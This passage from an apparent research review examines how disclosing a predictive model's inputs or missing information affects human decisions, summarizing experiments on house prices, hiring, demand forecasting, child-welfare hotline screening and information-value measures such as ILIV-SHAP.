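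This is encouraging for facts that clearly make a case more or less serious. A small child left alone overnight makes a case more serious, and a worker who adjusts for this somewhat too little or too much will probably still improve on the score. Knowing that the model lacks the information does not help much with second-hand impressions that people interpret in opposite ways. For example, some readers would take a caller's flat tone as a sign that nothing much is wrong, and others as a sign of fear.

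Users also need to know what the model assumes about the missing feature. The algorithm in the experiments used 131 + 1.6A, which treats B as zero. Developers usually fit a model to past cases, however, so its predictions reflect the average value of the missing feature. Suppose that B averages 40 and is unrelated to A. A model fitted to enough products without access to B would predict 161 + 1.6A, because the constant would include the average effect of B, 30 units. If B were 120, the right adjustment to this prediction would be +60, not +90 as it would be for the algorithm in the experiments. If B were 4, the right adjustment would be −27, even though B has a positive effect on demand.

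A user who reads that the model does not use B could easily reason that B is 4 and adds 3 units, and so raise the prediction from 241 to 244 when the true demand is 214. The user should instead compare B with its usual value. At a hotline, nearly every call contains something worrying, because that is why people call, and the model's risk estimates already reflect the usual level of worry. A worker should raise the estimate only when a call is worse than the usual call about families with similar records. A milder call is a reason to lower it. For example, the 30 percent estimate for the hundred families near the start was too high for those with milder calls. A short note in the list of inputs could explain that the prediction is for a typical case with these records.

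The experiments also used much simpler inputs than most working systems. A sentence naming one feature is easy to read and remember, but the Colorado screening model described earlier has 461 features, so its designers would have to group them under headings such as "past child welfare referrals". A heading may lead users to think the model has more information than it does, as "current allegation" would for the Allegheny tool. Designers could prevent this by writing "category of allegation only", but they would have to anticipate the misunderstanding. To do that, they would need to understand what users are likely to know and assume, and feature transparency was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

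### From the experiment to the workplace

Balakrishnan and colleagues used a one-sentence disclosure, checked that participants understood it, and repeated it for each product. The 25 percent reduction in error therefore shows the effect of a disclosure that people had understood and could see each time they made a prediction. A line in a manual, or a notice that users click past when they first open the software, may reduce error much less. A workplace could easily print the sentence beside every prediction. The comprehension check would be harder to copy, and the experiment does not show how much of the benefit depended on it. People may also stop reading a sentence that they see on every case for months, while the experiment covered only 20 products.

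The researchers also made A and B independent, so knowing a product's A didn't help predict its B. The model's prediction therefore included none of B's effect, and participants could safely add all of it. In most real data, the missing information overlaps with the inputs. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines this complication as correlation neglect, which a later section covers. The task's simplicity may also help explain why an experiment with house prices, discussed later, gave less encouraging results.

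The participants were not professionals making predictions in their own field. Experts might know better when their private information matters, but expertise does not remove every problem of this kind. According to a thesis summary from MIT Sloan, professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

Two field experiments summarised in the special issue's introduction suggest what experienced staff can add. Kesavan and colleagues studied an American chain of car-parts shops that let people adjust the forecasts going into its inventory algorithm. The adjustments raised profits by 4.92 percent on average and helped most with high-margin products, products from large suppliers, and products with little sales history. People probably add more where the sales history is short because the algorithm has less data.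 In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues had evaluators assess loan applications together with an algorithm, under four conditions that varied the richness of the information and whether the evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators working with the algorithm did better than either did alone in all four conditions.

Both experiments show that staff can improve on an algorithm in ordinary business, though neither tested a list of inputs. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that staff can do so even without seeing the algorithm's reasoning, so disclosure may add less in a workplace where people have already learned its weak points than it did among online participants who were new to it. Kesavan and colleagues also found that forecast accuracy is not enough to judge such a system, because profits and accuracy can change differently. The same caution applies to the demand experiments,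 which measured prediction error. At a hotline, a large improvement in a worker's risk estimate may not affect the decision if the worker would have sent an investigator anyway, but a small improvement may change it in a borderline case.

Feature transparency also relies on users to think of the missing fact themselves. Participants in the demand task had only one piece of private information to consider, but a hotline worker who has just spent twenty minutes on the phone may have heard dozens of things that are not in the records. A list of administrative databases does not remind the worker to consider, for example, whether another adult regularly looks after the child, even though the worker may know the answer or could find out by asking the caller.

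## Telling users which information the model lacks

Holstein and colleagues propose showing users messages known as prompts about unobservables. Each prompt names information that the model lacks and invites the user to consider it. For example, a designer could add the line "This score does not take into account who is caring for the child now" to a hotline worker's screen, to remind the worker of something that a list of inputs would not bring to mind.

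A prompt can be much shorter than a list of the model's inputs. The Colorado screening model has 461 features, but its designers might need only four or five lines to name the main things workers learn from a call. If the prompt appears beside each prediction, a worker who notices something missing may still be able to ask the caller about it.

Prompts can also cover impressions that would be hard to record. In earlier field studies, Holstein and other researchers watched teachers use software that gave real-time recommendations about their students. The teachers usually checked these against the students' body language and what the students said about their difficulties, and often reinterpreted or dismissed the recommendations as a result. A prompt could remind a teacher to look at the student without requiring the teacher to type anything. This helps because, as Holstein and colleagues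 note, experts who have to write down their criteria sometimes switch to ones that are easier to state but less reliable.

In other settings, the missing information is ordinary data. Holstein and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses recordings of brain activity to predict whether a comatose patient will recover after a cardiac arrest. The doctor may also have test results that the algorithm doesn't use, and a prompt could name those tests.

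To write these prompts, designers have to guess what users might know, and they can often name only a general topic, such as the caller's possible motives. An incomplete prompt could also mislead people, because a worker who reads that the model lacks three things may assume it has everything else.

### The house-price experiment

Holstein and colleagues tested prompts in an online experiment in which people predicted the sale prices of houses. For each house, participants saw a table of eight features and a prediction from a model. The model had only five of the features. In the version with prompts at every prediction, the screen highlighted the other three in yellow. One of the houses looked like this:

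| Feature | Value | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Full baths | 2 | Yes |
| Half baths | 0 | No |
| Heating | Gas air | Yes |
| Paved drive | Yes | No |
| Material and finish (out of 10) | 8 | Yes |
| Overall condition (out of 10) | 5 | No |
| Year built | 2004 | No |
| Zoning | Residential low density | No |

A message told participants that the model did not have access to the highlighted information and listed the three features again. It continued, "You may want to take this into consideration as you make your own prediction." The model predicted $197,859 for this house.

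The researchers recruited 664 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and through Facebook groups and Nextdoor. Each received $6, and the most accurate 10 percent earned another $6. The houses came from a public dataset of sales in Ames, Iowa, but participants learned only that all the houses were in the same American town and had sold around the same time. They saw no photographs.

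Everyone first predicted prices for 12 training houses. After each prediction, the screen showed the actual price beside the participant's prediction and the model's. Participants then predicted prices for 12 test houses without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **No prompts:** participants saw the eight features and the model's prediction, but no message about what the model lacked.
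- **Initial prompt:** participants saw the message once, at the start of training.
- **Initial and repeated prompts:** participants saw the message at the start and again with every house, in both training and testing.

Comparing the two prompted groups was meant to separate the effect of knowing that the model lacks information from the effect of thinking, at each prediction, about what is missing.

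The model was a linear regression, which predicts a price by adding up weighted features. Holstein and colleagues removed three features from it so that participants would have useful private information. The reduced model was 69.77 percent accurate, compared with 80.63 percent for a model with all eight features. Restoring the rating of material and finish raised accuracy by 6.23 percentage points, and restoring the number of full baths raised it by 4.64. Restoring the type of heating added only 0.80, because features already in the model carried most of the same information.

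The researchers also made sure that participants could not do well by always going above the model's prediction. In each phase, the three missing features would have raised the prediction for half the houses and lowered it for the other half.

Two aspects of this design limit what the results can show about prompts in a workplace. Participants in every condition could see the values of the missing features, so nobody had to recall or look for them. At a hotline, a prompt may be most useful for reminding the worker of something that is not on the screen. Highlighting three of the eight features also implied that the model had the other five, so participants could infer its inputs from the prompt. A prompt about a phone call would not allow this, because nobody can list everything a worker might know.

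### How the prompts changed participants' predictions

To find out how people arrived at their prices, Holstein and colleagues fitted a regression that estimated each participant's prediction from the model's prediction and the three missing features. The weight of each could differ between conditions, and the regression accounted for houses that participants generally priced high or low. The researchers then calculated the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between participants' predictions and the regression's estimates. A large error means that something else influenced people's predictions, such as the year a house was built, or that they were guessing erratically.

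With repeated prompts, this unexplained variation fell to almost half. The whole reduction came from the 172 participants who reported spending "a lot" or "a great deal" of time browsing homes online. In the other two conditions, their predictions showed much more unexplained variation than those of the 492 people with less experience. With repeated prompts, the two groups showed about the same amount.

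Holstein and colleagues conclude that experienced participants had been relying on their own reading of all the features, and that repeated prompts led them to combine the model's prediction with the missing features instead. Some participants' comments support this. One experienced participant who saw only the initial prompt said the model's predictions were no help, especially since they were missing information. This participant understood the message but used it as a reason to ignore the model.

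An experienced participant who saw repeated prompts started from the model's prediction and "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing features. The participant took this to mean one or two full baths and average material quality, then adjusted the price up or down. This is close to the right way to use a model fitted to past sales, and the participant worked it out alone, since the prompt didn't include the model's assumptions.

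The statistical evidence for a change of strategy is less clear than these comments suggest. Among experienced participants, the average weights on the model's prediction and on the missing features did not differ significantly between conditions, but the scatter around those averages fell. Squaring the differences gives large ones extra influence, so a few people with extreme predictions could have produced much of the gap in a group this small. Also, "experience" here meant time spent looking at property listings, which is very different from the training of a hotline worker or a doctor.

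Repeated prompts led less experienced participants to give more weight to the rating of material and finish, the most informative of the features the model lacked. Without prompts, their predicted price rose by 0.217 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the rating. Repeated prompts added 0.093 to this figure. The initial prompt alone had no comparable effect.

However, many people found the useful features without help. Across all conditions, 80 percent of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features when describing their strategies. Bathrooms came up in 62 percent of the answers, material and finish in 51 percent, and heating in only 4 percent. One participant in the group without prompts raised the model's prediction when the ratings were above 6 and lowered it when they were lower. This participant also took the year built into account, which the model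 had already done. A prompt would have shown that the year was not among the missing features.

Heating tested whether prompts draw attention to information of little use. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompts nudged less experienced participants to try using heating during training, until feedback taught them that it did not help. Their published estimates seem to show the opposite, since heating had a weight of 0.146 during training among less experienced participants without prompts, but about 0.05 in either prompted group. Participants also had little opportunity to learn about heating, because 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the risk of double counting, which arises when users adjust for a missing feature that the model's inputs already reflect.

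### Why accuracy did not improve

A separate regression compared the size of participants' errors, meaning the distance between their predictions and the actual sale prices, across the three conditions. Neither kind of prompt significantly reduced error. In every condition, participants were much more accurate than the model, by an average of $17,841 per house:

| Condition | Average reduction in error compared with the model |
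|---|---|
| No prompts | $17,466 |
| Initial prompt | $15,560 |
| Initial and repeated prompts | $20,226 |

All participants saw the same houses, so the differences between these figures are also differences in participants' own errors. People who saw repeated prompts were about $2,760 closer to the sale price than people who saw none. The estimated effect was about 1.6 times its standard error, below the ratio of about 2 that researchers usually require to call an effect significant. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm.

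Holstein and colleagues think prompts may have made little difference to accuracy because participants in all conditions had learned to use the features the model lacked. With only eight features, people could read the whole table for every house. Feedback during training showed them where the model was wrong. If a well-finished house sold for far more than the model predicted, a participant could learn to adjust for the finish without knowing why the model had missed it.

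Hotline workers, by contrast, have hundreds of pieces of information available and do not find out immediately whether a decision was right. Holstein and colleagues expect that prompts could help more under those conditions, but they did not test this. More information might instead make prompts less effective, if users stop reading them or cannot tell which of the named facts matter.

Feedback may also help explain the contrast with *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, where naming the model's inputs reduced error by 25 percent. The housing task also required participants to judge three missing features at once, while the other task had only one, which was unrelated to the model's input. Newer houses may well have better finishes, so the model's prediction could already include part of the finish's value. Nobody has compared the two disclosures on the same task, so the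 difference in results does not show that naming inputs works better than naming missing information.

Among less experienced participants in the experiment, those who saw the prompt only at the start made larger errors than those who saw no prompt. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the initial prompt may have reduced trust in the model without teaching people how to use it better. Repeated prompts may have avoided this by limiting people's doubts to three specific features.

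However, the weight that these participants gave the model's prediction did not change significantly, whereas it should have fallen if the initial prompt had simply reduced trust. They also predicted higher prices overall than the group without prompts, which suggests another possible explanation. Someone who reads that the model lacks the number of bathrooms may reason that bathrooms add value, so the true price must be higher. But the model's predictions already reflected a typical number of bathrooms, and for half the houses the missing features should have lowered the price. The group with repeated prompts showed no such upward shift. If this explanation is right, a prompt should state, as a list of inputs should, that the prediction is for a typical case.

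This harm could be due to chance. It only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of six reported comparisons. These covered two prompted conditions, both for all participants and for each level of experience. The result is a good reason to test a single notice before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that such notices generally do harm.

Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information about a tool to be available whenever they used it, preferably within the software. They also recommended presentations, e-learning and practice sessions to help doctors remember how the model works. One clinician thought a presentation might be easier to retain if doctors could use the model on the same day. In the house-price experiment, people used the model immediately after the initial prompt,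 but their predictions still did not improve. A page about the model that doctors can open when they choose is less intrusive than a prompt repeated in every case, but a doctor who has forgotten that the model lacks some information has no reason to open it.

### Effects that average accuracy does not capture

Prompts can change decisions without changing their average accuracy. Two groups of hotline workers might make the same number of mistakes, for example, while one misses more infants and the other misses more teenagers. Holstein and colleagues therefore recommend checking how prompts affect fairness as well as accuracy. They also point out that prompts may help ensure that decision-makers consider important information, which can affect how fair the procedure is. A family might reasonably object if a worker never considered what the caller said, even if the score alone would have led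 to the same decision.

Prompts might also make workers more consistent. Allegheny hotline workers disagreed about whether the model considered the current allegation, and Holstein and colleagues expect such differences to affect how workers use the score. A standard message would give all workers the same information about what the model lacks. The reduced scatter among experienced participants in the housing task offers some support for this, though workers can also be consistently wrong.

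Some prompts could make decisions less fair, such as a message reminding doctors that a model has no information about a patient's emotional state. Holstein and colleagues warn that a doctor's ability to read a patient's emotions may depend on whether they share a social and cultural background. If the doctor misreads patients from other backgrounds, the prompt would give those misreadings more influence. In the housing task, every participant saw the same rating for material and finish, so this problem could not arise. A study of prompts about personal impressions would need to measure how accurate those impressions are for different groups of people.

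### When users know the gap but also see the AI's reasoning

Designers can also warn people about a model's weaknesses without naming a missing input. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants made 40 predictions with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The AI could report its confidence and its accuracy for similar people.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied people who knew which information an AI lacked. In their online experiment, 752 participants played hiring managers and decided which job candidates to hire. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for "Personality Fit", which stood for what a manager might learn from meeting a candidate. Before this second set, the researchers told all participants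 that the AI did not have the Personality Fit rating.

The missing rating, Personality Fit, had the largest weight in the formula Chen and colleagues used to generate the correct decisions. Its weight was 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. A candidate who lost two points on Personality Fit and gained one on each of the other ratings therefore had a lower total score. Participants and the AI had the same ten past hiring decisions to learn from. Participants practised on these at the start and again, with Personality Fit included, before the second set. They received no feedback on their own decisions.

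For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents. The recommendations came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that reasons in text before answering. Some participants saw a brief version of this reasoning, others a longer version with three lines of argument, and the rest saw only a message that the AI was thinking.

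Participants used the new information. Among those who saw no reasoning, agreement with the AI fell from 88.7 percent for the first set of candidates to 77.3 percent for the second, and accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points. Agreement in the second set was higher in the groups that saw reasoning, at 81.3 percent with the brief version and 81.7 percent with the longer one. Their accuracy rose less, by 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one.

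Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants trust the AI too much and neglect what only they knew, even though they had already made their own decision and knew the AI lacked this information. The effect was moderate, since even the group with the longest reasoning kept more than four fifths of the improvement. Some of the difference may also be because reasoning had made participants slightly more accurate with the first set of candidates, when following the AI was a good strategy, which left them less room to improve.

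Because every participant learned that the AI lacked Personality Fit, the experiment cannot show how much this disclosure helped. The improvement between the two sets also reflects the new rating and the extra practice. A group that received the rating without the disclosure would have separated the disclosure's effect from the others. The researchers also did not vary how often they reminded people that the AI lacked the rating, so a message beside each recommendation might have counteracted the influence of the reasoning.

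The result still matters for designers who plan to put a prompt on the same screen as an AI's reasoning. In this experiment, the reasoning consisted of several sentences about education and experience, which participants could already see. It could not include the rating, which only participants had. Chen and colleagues add that experts might respond differently from online participants. Doctors may be harder to sway because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or easier to sway if the AI's reasoning uses the technical language of their field.

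## Showing only the information that adds to what the other party knows

A list of the inputs a model has or lacks gives every item equal prominence. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, for example, the prompt highlighted the type of heating as clearly as the rating of material and finish, although knowing the type of heating would hardly have improved the model's predictions.

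A tool can also show a piece of information only if it could improve the decision. Whether it could depends on what the user already knows. Four earlier referrals may be strong evidence of risk, but pointing them out doesn't help a hotline worker who has just read the file. One of the Allegheny screeners made a similar point when asking for a display of only unusual factors.

Complementary information is information that would improve a decision and that the other party's judgment doesn't already reflect. A designer can look for facts that the model could add to the person's judgment, or that the person could add to the model's.

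### What a piece of information is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure this. They start by assigning a payoff to each combination of decision and outcome, and illustrate it with the choice of whether to take an umbrella:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −50 |
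| Leave it at home | −100 | 0 |

With these payoffs, taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

Let R(V) be the highest average payoff that anyone could achieve by choosing on the basis of a signal V, such as a forecast. The value that V adds to a person's existing decisions, D, is then

value of V given D = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the best payoff that someone could achieve knowing only what the person decided, and it can be higher than the person's own payoff. For example, someone who took an umbrella only on dry days would get wet when it rained, but an observer could predict the weather perfectly from their choices. The formula therefore measures the information in people's decisions, not how well they use it.

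Suppose that over 100 days a person takes an umbrella whenever the sky is cloudy and never checks the forecast. In this invented example, the days divide as follows:

| Person's choice | Forecast | Rainy days | Dry days | Best choice given both | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Wet | 27 | 3 | Take | −150 |
| Take | Dry | 3 | 17 | Leave | −300 |
| Leave | Wet | 3 | 7 | Leave | −300 |
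| Leave | Dry | 2 | 38 | Leave | −200 |

Someone who knew both the person's choice and the forecast could average −9.5 per day, for a total of −950. Someone who knew only the person's choice could do no better than copy it, averaging −15 per day. The forecast therefore adds 5.5 per day.

The whole gain comes from the 20 days when the person would have carried an umbrella and the forecast was dry. On the ten days when the person left it at home and the forecast was wet, the chance of rain was still only 30 percent, so the forecast did not change the best choice.

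Knowing whether it is cloudy is very valuable to someone who knows nothing else about the day. It raises the best average they can achieve from −32.5, the result of always taking the umbrella, to −15. But it adds nothing for a person whose choices already reflect it. A list of relevant information would include both the clouds and the forecast without showing that the clouds add nothing for this person.

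The same calculation also gives the amount that the person's choices add to the forecast. The forecast alone allows an average of −10, so the choices add only 0.5.

These values depend on the payoffs. If the loss from getting wet were 150 instead of 100, the umbrella would be worth taking at any chance of rain above 25 percent, and the wet forecast would change the best choice on those ten days. Guo and colleagues give the example of doctors who weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. When the payoffs are in dispute, a designer can check whether one signal is worth at least as much as another under all of them.

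### Estimating the value from past cases

Designers rarely know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate them from past cases. Guo and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Collect cases with a record of the signal, the person's own decision and the outcome.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the person's decision alone, and another that predicts it from the decision and the signal together.
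3. For each case, find the choice with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
4. Score both choices against what actually happened, and subtract the payoff of the choice made without the signal from the payoff of the choice made with it.
5. Average these differences over all the cases.

The fitted probabilities need to be well calibrated. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. The estimated information value also depends on the fitting method. Guo and colleagues got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same set of chest X-rays with three standard methods.

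Testing signals one at a time can miss useful combinations. If two switches control a hall light, you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you may be able to from the positions of both. Guo and colleagues suggest averaging each signal's contribution over many combinations with the others.

By this measure, in a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information value, and people's own judgments about 15 percent. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their revised judgments still contained only about 30 percent. The analysis suggested that knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's predictions, so a designer could draw users' attention to flickering.

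The researchers also compared five image models with radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests as evidence of heart problems. Every model added at least 20 percent of the total available value to the reports, and the reports added something to every model. But the researchers had reduced each report to one of three labels (positive, negative or uncertain), discarding everything else the radiologist had written, so the figures may overstate how much the models could add to what a radiologist knows.

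A high value shows only that there is room for improvement. In data from 1,088 participants on four other tasks, AI advice helped most where it had the most to add. But advice on a census task improved people's judgments less than half as much as advice on a task about cities, even though it had more to add.

### Marking what the model adds

Guo and colleagues used the measure to design a kind of explanation called ILIV-SHAP. It builds on SHAP, a common technique that splits a prediction into the contributions of individual features. SHAP might show, for example, that a house's age lowered its predicted price by $11,500. It calculates this by taking the difference between predictions with and without the feature and averaging it over combinations of the other features.

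ILIV-SHAP instead divides up the prediction's value to the user. It estimates how much someone who has already made a guess could gain from the model's prediction, and how much of that gain each feature provides. The house's age may have a large effect on the predicted price but a low ILIV-SHAP score if people already allow for it. A feature scores highly when the model's use of it corrects errors that people tend to make.

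The researchers tested these explanations with 421 people in the United States. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's predictions. To create information that people could not use themselves, the researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the rating of material and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales.

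One model used all six features, with some noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Both were wrong by a little over 14 percent of the price on average, but the researchers estimated that the six-feature model could reduce the percentage error of people's guesses by 4.61 points, compared with 2.00 for the four-feature model.

Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, or the prediction with SHAP values and highlights on the features with high ILIV-SHAP scores. The table shows how far their average percentage error fell between the first guess and the revision:

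| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature model | 5.96 points | 5.88 points | 6.94 points |
| Four-feature model | 6.33 points | 6.22 points | 5.31 points |

With the six-feature model, highlights improved the result by about one percentage point, or roughly $2,000 on a $200,000 house. The difference was significant compared with SHAP alone (p = 0.002) and with no explanation (p = 0.010). However, these tests seem to treat all the revised guesses as independent, although each person made 12, so the p-values are probably too low.

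With the four-feature model, highlights had the opposite effect, and participants improved least when they saw them. The highlights may have encouraged people to move towards the model where it added little. A designer would therefore need to measure how much a model adds before deciding whether to highlight anything.

Guo and colleagues also expected the six-feature model to help people more overall. Across all three displays, it reduced error by 6.24 points, compared with 5.96 for the four-feature model, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the four-feature model did slightly better. The experiment gives some support for using highlights, but little for choosing a model by its estimated complementary value alone.

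The highlights also relied on other people's guesses about the same houses, so they show what the model adds to a typical participant's judgment. They may be wrong for a user with unusual knowledge. For example, an estate agent who recognised the disguised features would have needed different highlights.

### A photograph the model never saw

People can also add information to a model's prediction. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, trained a model to predict house prices in California from the street, city, floor area, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They also showed some participants a photograph of each house, and told all participants that the model had no access to the photographs.

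Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw the model's prediction with a range of likely prices, and then adjusted it. The researchers analysed results from 101 people, 48 of whom had seen the photographs. The average errors were:

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| People with the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

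Only people with photographs did significantly better than the model alone. Both groups knew that the model lacked the photographs, so the experiment shows the benefit of having them, not of being told that the model lacked them.

The photographs reduced error by $50,772 for people working alone but by only $12,086 when they also had the model's prediction. Some of what a photograph shows, such as the size of the house, may already have been in the model's inputs. People may also have stayed too close to the prediction to make full use of what they saw. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows why designers shouldn't judge information by its value to someone working without the tool.

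Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, later calculated how much of the possible improvement participants had achieved. If participants with photographs had always chosen the better of their own estimate and the model's, they would have reduced the model's average error by $61,970. They achieved $27,860 of this, or 45 percent, but lost $12,789 by making other predictions worse. Participants without photographs achieved 34 percent of a possible $42,995 and lost about as much by making other predictions worse. The photographs therefore seem to have helped people see where to depart from the model.

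A second experiment in the same study gives stronger support for choosing models by what they add. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with either an ordinary model or one trained to do well on images that people found difficult. The researchers chose the images so that both models would have the same error rate on them, 26.66 percent. People working with the specially trained model made errors on 14.6 percent of the images, compared with 24.7 percent for people with the ordinary model. On the full test set, the specially trained model had a higher error rate than the ordinary one, 33.75 percent compared with 26.66 percent.

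### Detecting whether experts know something the model does not

Hemmer and colleagues knew what their participants could see and the model could not. An organisation may not know whether its experienced staff have any useful private information. *Distinguishing the Indistinguishable* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) addresses this problem with a method that, as Guo and colleagues describe it, brings human decisions into a prediction when people can tell apart cases that look the same to the algorithm.

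Suppose a worker hears the calls about the hundred families with identical records and sorts the families into high-risk and low-risk groups. If the worker had only the records to go on, placements should be about equally common in both groups. A large gap is evidence that the worker has information the model lacks.

The comparison is harder at a real hotline. A worker who thinks a family is high-risk sends an investigator, and an investigation makes a placement more likely. The worker's judgment could then seem to predict the outcome partly because it helped cause it. Hospital admissions, which Grimon and Mills used, would be a better check.

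An organisation can learn from such a comparison whether to keep its experts involved, and for which kinds of case, but not what those experts know. A gap in the results for the hundred families would be the same whether the worker had responded to the toddler left alone, the caller's voice or the name of a street, so a designer could not use it to decide what to put in a prompt.

### Choosing a few facts to show

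A tool may have more relevant information than anyone has time to read. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies software that selects a few facts about each case and gives no prediction. For example, a hiring manager might see the three most important details of each application. The facts are easy to check, and the manager can combine them with private information. The paper contrasts this with a summary written by a language model, which may contain errors.

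However, the choice of which fact to show can itself be informative. Suppose one in five houses of every size has structural damage, which lowers the price by $50,000, and a house-price tool shows one fact per house. It shows the damage if there is any, and otherwise the floor area.

A user who knows the rule and sees a floor area can infer that the house is undamaged. Guo and Spiess call such a user sophisticated. A naive user doesn't make this inference and assumes that everything else is average for a house of that size. This user deducts $10,000 for possible damage, a fifth of $50,000, and so underestimates the value of every undamaged house by that amount, even though everything on the screen is true.

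More elaborate rules can mislead naive users much more. Suppose a tool shows the number of fireplaces when a house is expensive and the size of the garage when it is cheap. A user who knows this rule can tell from either fact whether the house is expensive, while a naive user learns only the fact itself. Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones. It can also be computationally infeasible to find, whereas finding the best rule for naive users is manageable as long as the number of facts shown is fixed. They recommend designing for naive users, although this can mean that sophisticated users learn much less than they could have.

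They tested simple selection rules in a simulation with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten facts for each home cut the loss from inaccurate estimates by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than price, because a true fact can mislead someone who takes it at face value. For example, a small garden usually lowers a house's price, but not if the house is next to a park.

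The simulation involved no real users. Unlike most tools, the algorithm in the main model has access to all the features that determine which action is best, so it can identify which facts would mislead. A hotline tool can't determine this for a new call, because nobody yet knows what will happen to the child. It could still highlight facts that are unusual for families with similar records, with a short note that anything not shown is close to typical. Naive users may ignore the note, though, so a designer would need to test whether it changed their estimates.

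### Choosing when to show information

A tool can also withhold information in cases where it is unlikely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, measure the value of showing something by its effect on people's actual decisions:

value of showing = expected error without the information − expected error with it

If a tool can show the information in only some cases, it should do so where the information would reduce people's errors most, and never where it would have no effect or increase them. Estimating this reduction requires decisions on the same cases from people who had the information and people who did not. The researchers fit one model to predict people's errors with the information and another to predict them without it, then subtract the first prediction from the second.

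A test of this approach used decisions that people had already made in earlier experiments, where the extra information was advice from a machine-learning model. When people judged whether emails were fraudulent, they were about 79 percent accurate without advice and 76 percent with it. Showing advice for a selected 30 percent of emails would have raised accuracy to about 81 percent. A simpler rule, which showed advice when a model was least certain about the case, never did better than showing no advice. Advice on a difficult case doesn't necessarily help, especially if it is also likely to be wrong.

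Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants. Some could choose when to request advice, and others received it when the software chose. On distorted images, people were 80 percent accurate when the software chose and 77 percent when they chose, a significant difference. On emails, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 82 and 83 percent.

The email group may have missed out on a benefit because they were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. They followed it 85 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent among people who had requested it. If they had always followed it, their accuracy would have been 85 percent. The studies weren't designed to test this explanation, but it is a concern for any tool that interrupts users with selected information.

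Their method determines whether to show a fixed block of information, not which parts. The experiments tested a model's advice rather than messages about what information a model lacks. A county could apply the approach to prompts by showing them on a random selection of calls and seeing which kinds of call they improved.

### Information that nobody recorded

All five steps of Guo and colleagues' procedure depend on a record of the signal. The database has no field for the neighbour's account of the toddler, so nobody can compare models fitted with and without it. Designers can easily estimate the value of showing a worker the number of earlier referrals, but cannot directly estimate the value of reminding the worker to ask who is looking after the child tonight.

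The worker's decisions offer an indirect measure of what the worker knows beyond the model. If combining them with the model's predictions gives better predictions than the model alone, the worker must be using something that the model lacks or handles badly. But this measure captures only information that affected the decision, so it misses anything the worker heard and ignored or could have learned by asking one more question. Prompts are supposed to help with these omissions, so a designer who relied on past decisions could conclude that a prompt was worthless where workers most needed it.

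An organisation could record more information for a limited period. In the study of fake videos, researchers had labelled seven features by hand, including flickering faces, so Guo and colleagues could estimate what each would add. A county could have staff listen to a sample of calls and note whether each caller mentioned a child left alone. These notes would still leave out a caller's tone or a worker's sense that something was wrong, unless staff could describe them consistently enough to record.

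A randomised trial of prompts would not require recording the private information, because it would compare the decisions of workers who saw a prompt with those of workers who didn't. The county would need outcomes for both groups, including families that nobody investigated, and enough calls to detect what might be a small effect. The result would apply only to the prompts tested, so someone would still have to think of good questions to test.

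## What design guidelines and laws require tools to disclose about their inputs

One argument for telling users what information a model has and lacks is that nobody can independently review a recommendation without knowing what it is based on. On this view, designers owe that knowledge to anyone who has to answer for the decision, whether or not it improves the decision.

A doctor can ask a colleague giving a second opinion whether they have seen the patient's latest scan, but may have no way to find out whether a software recommendation took the scan into account. The doctor is equally responsible for the patient in both cases. Even if a trial found that doctors were equally accurate with and without a list of the software's inputs, the list would let them explain to a patient or a court why they had followed or departed from a recommendation, instead of saying only that the software is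 usually right.

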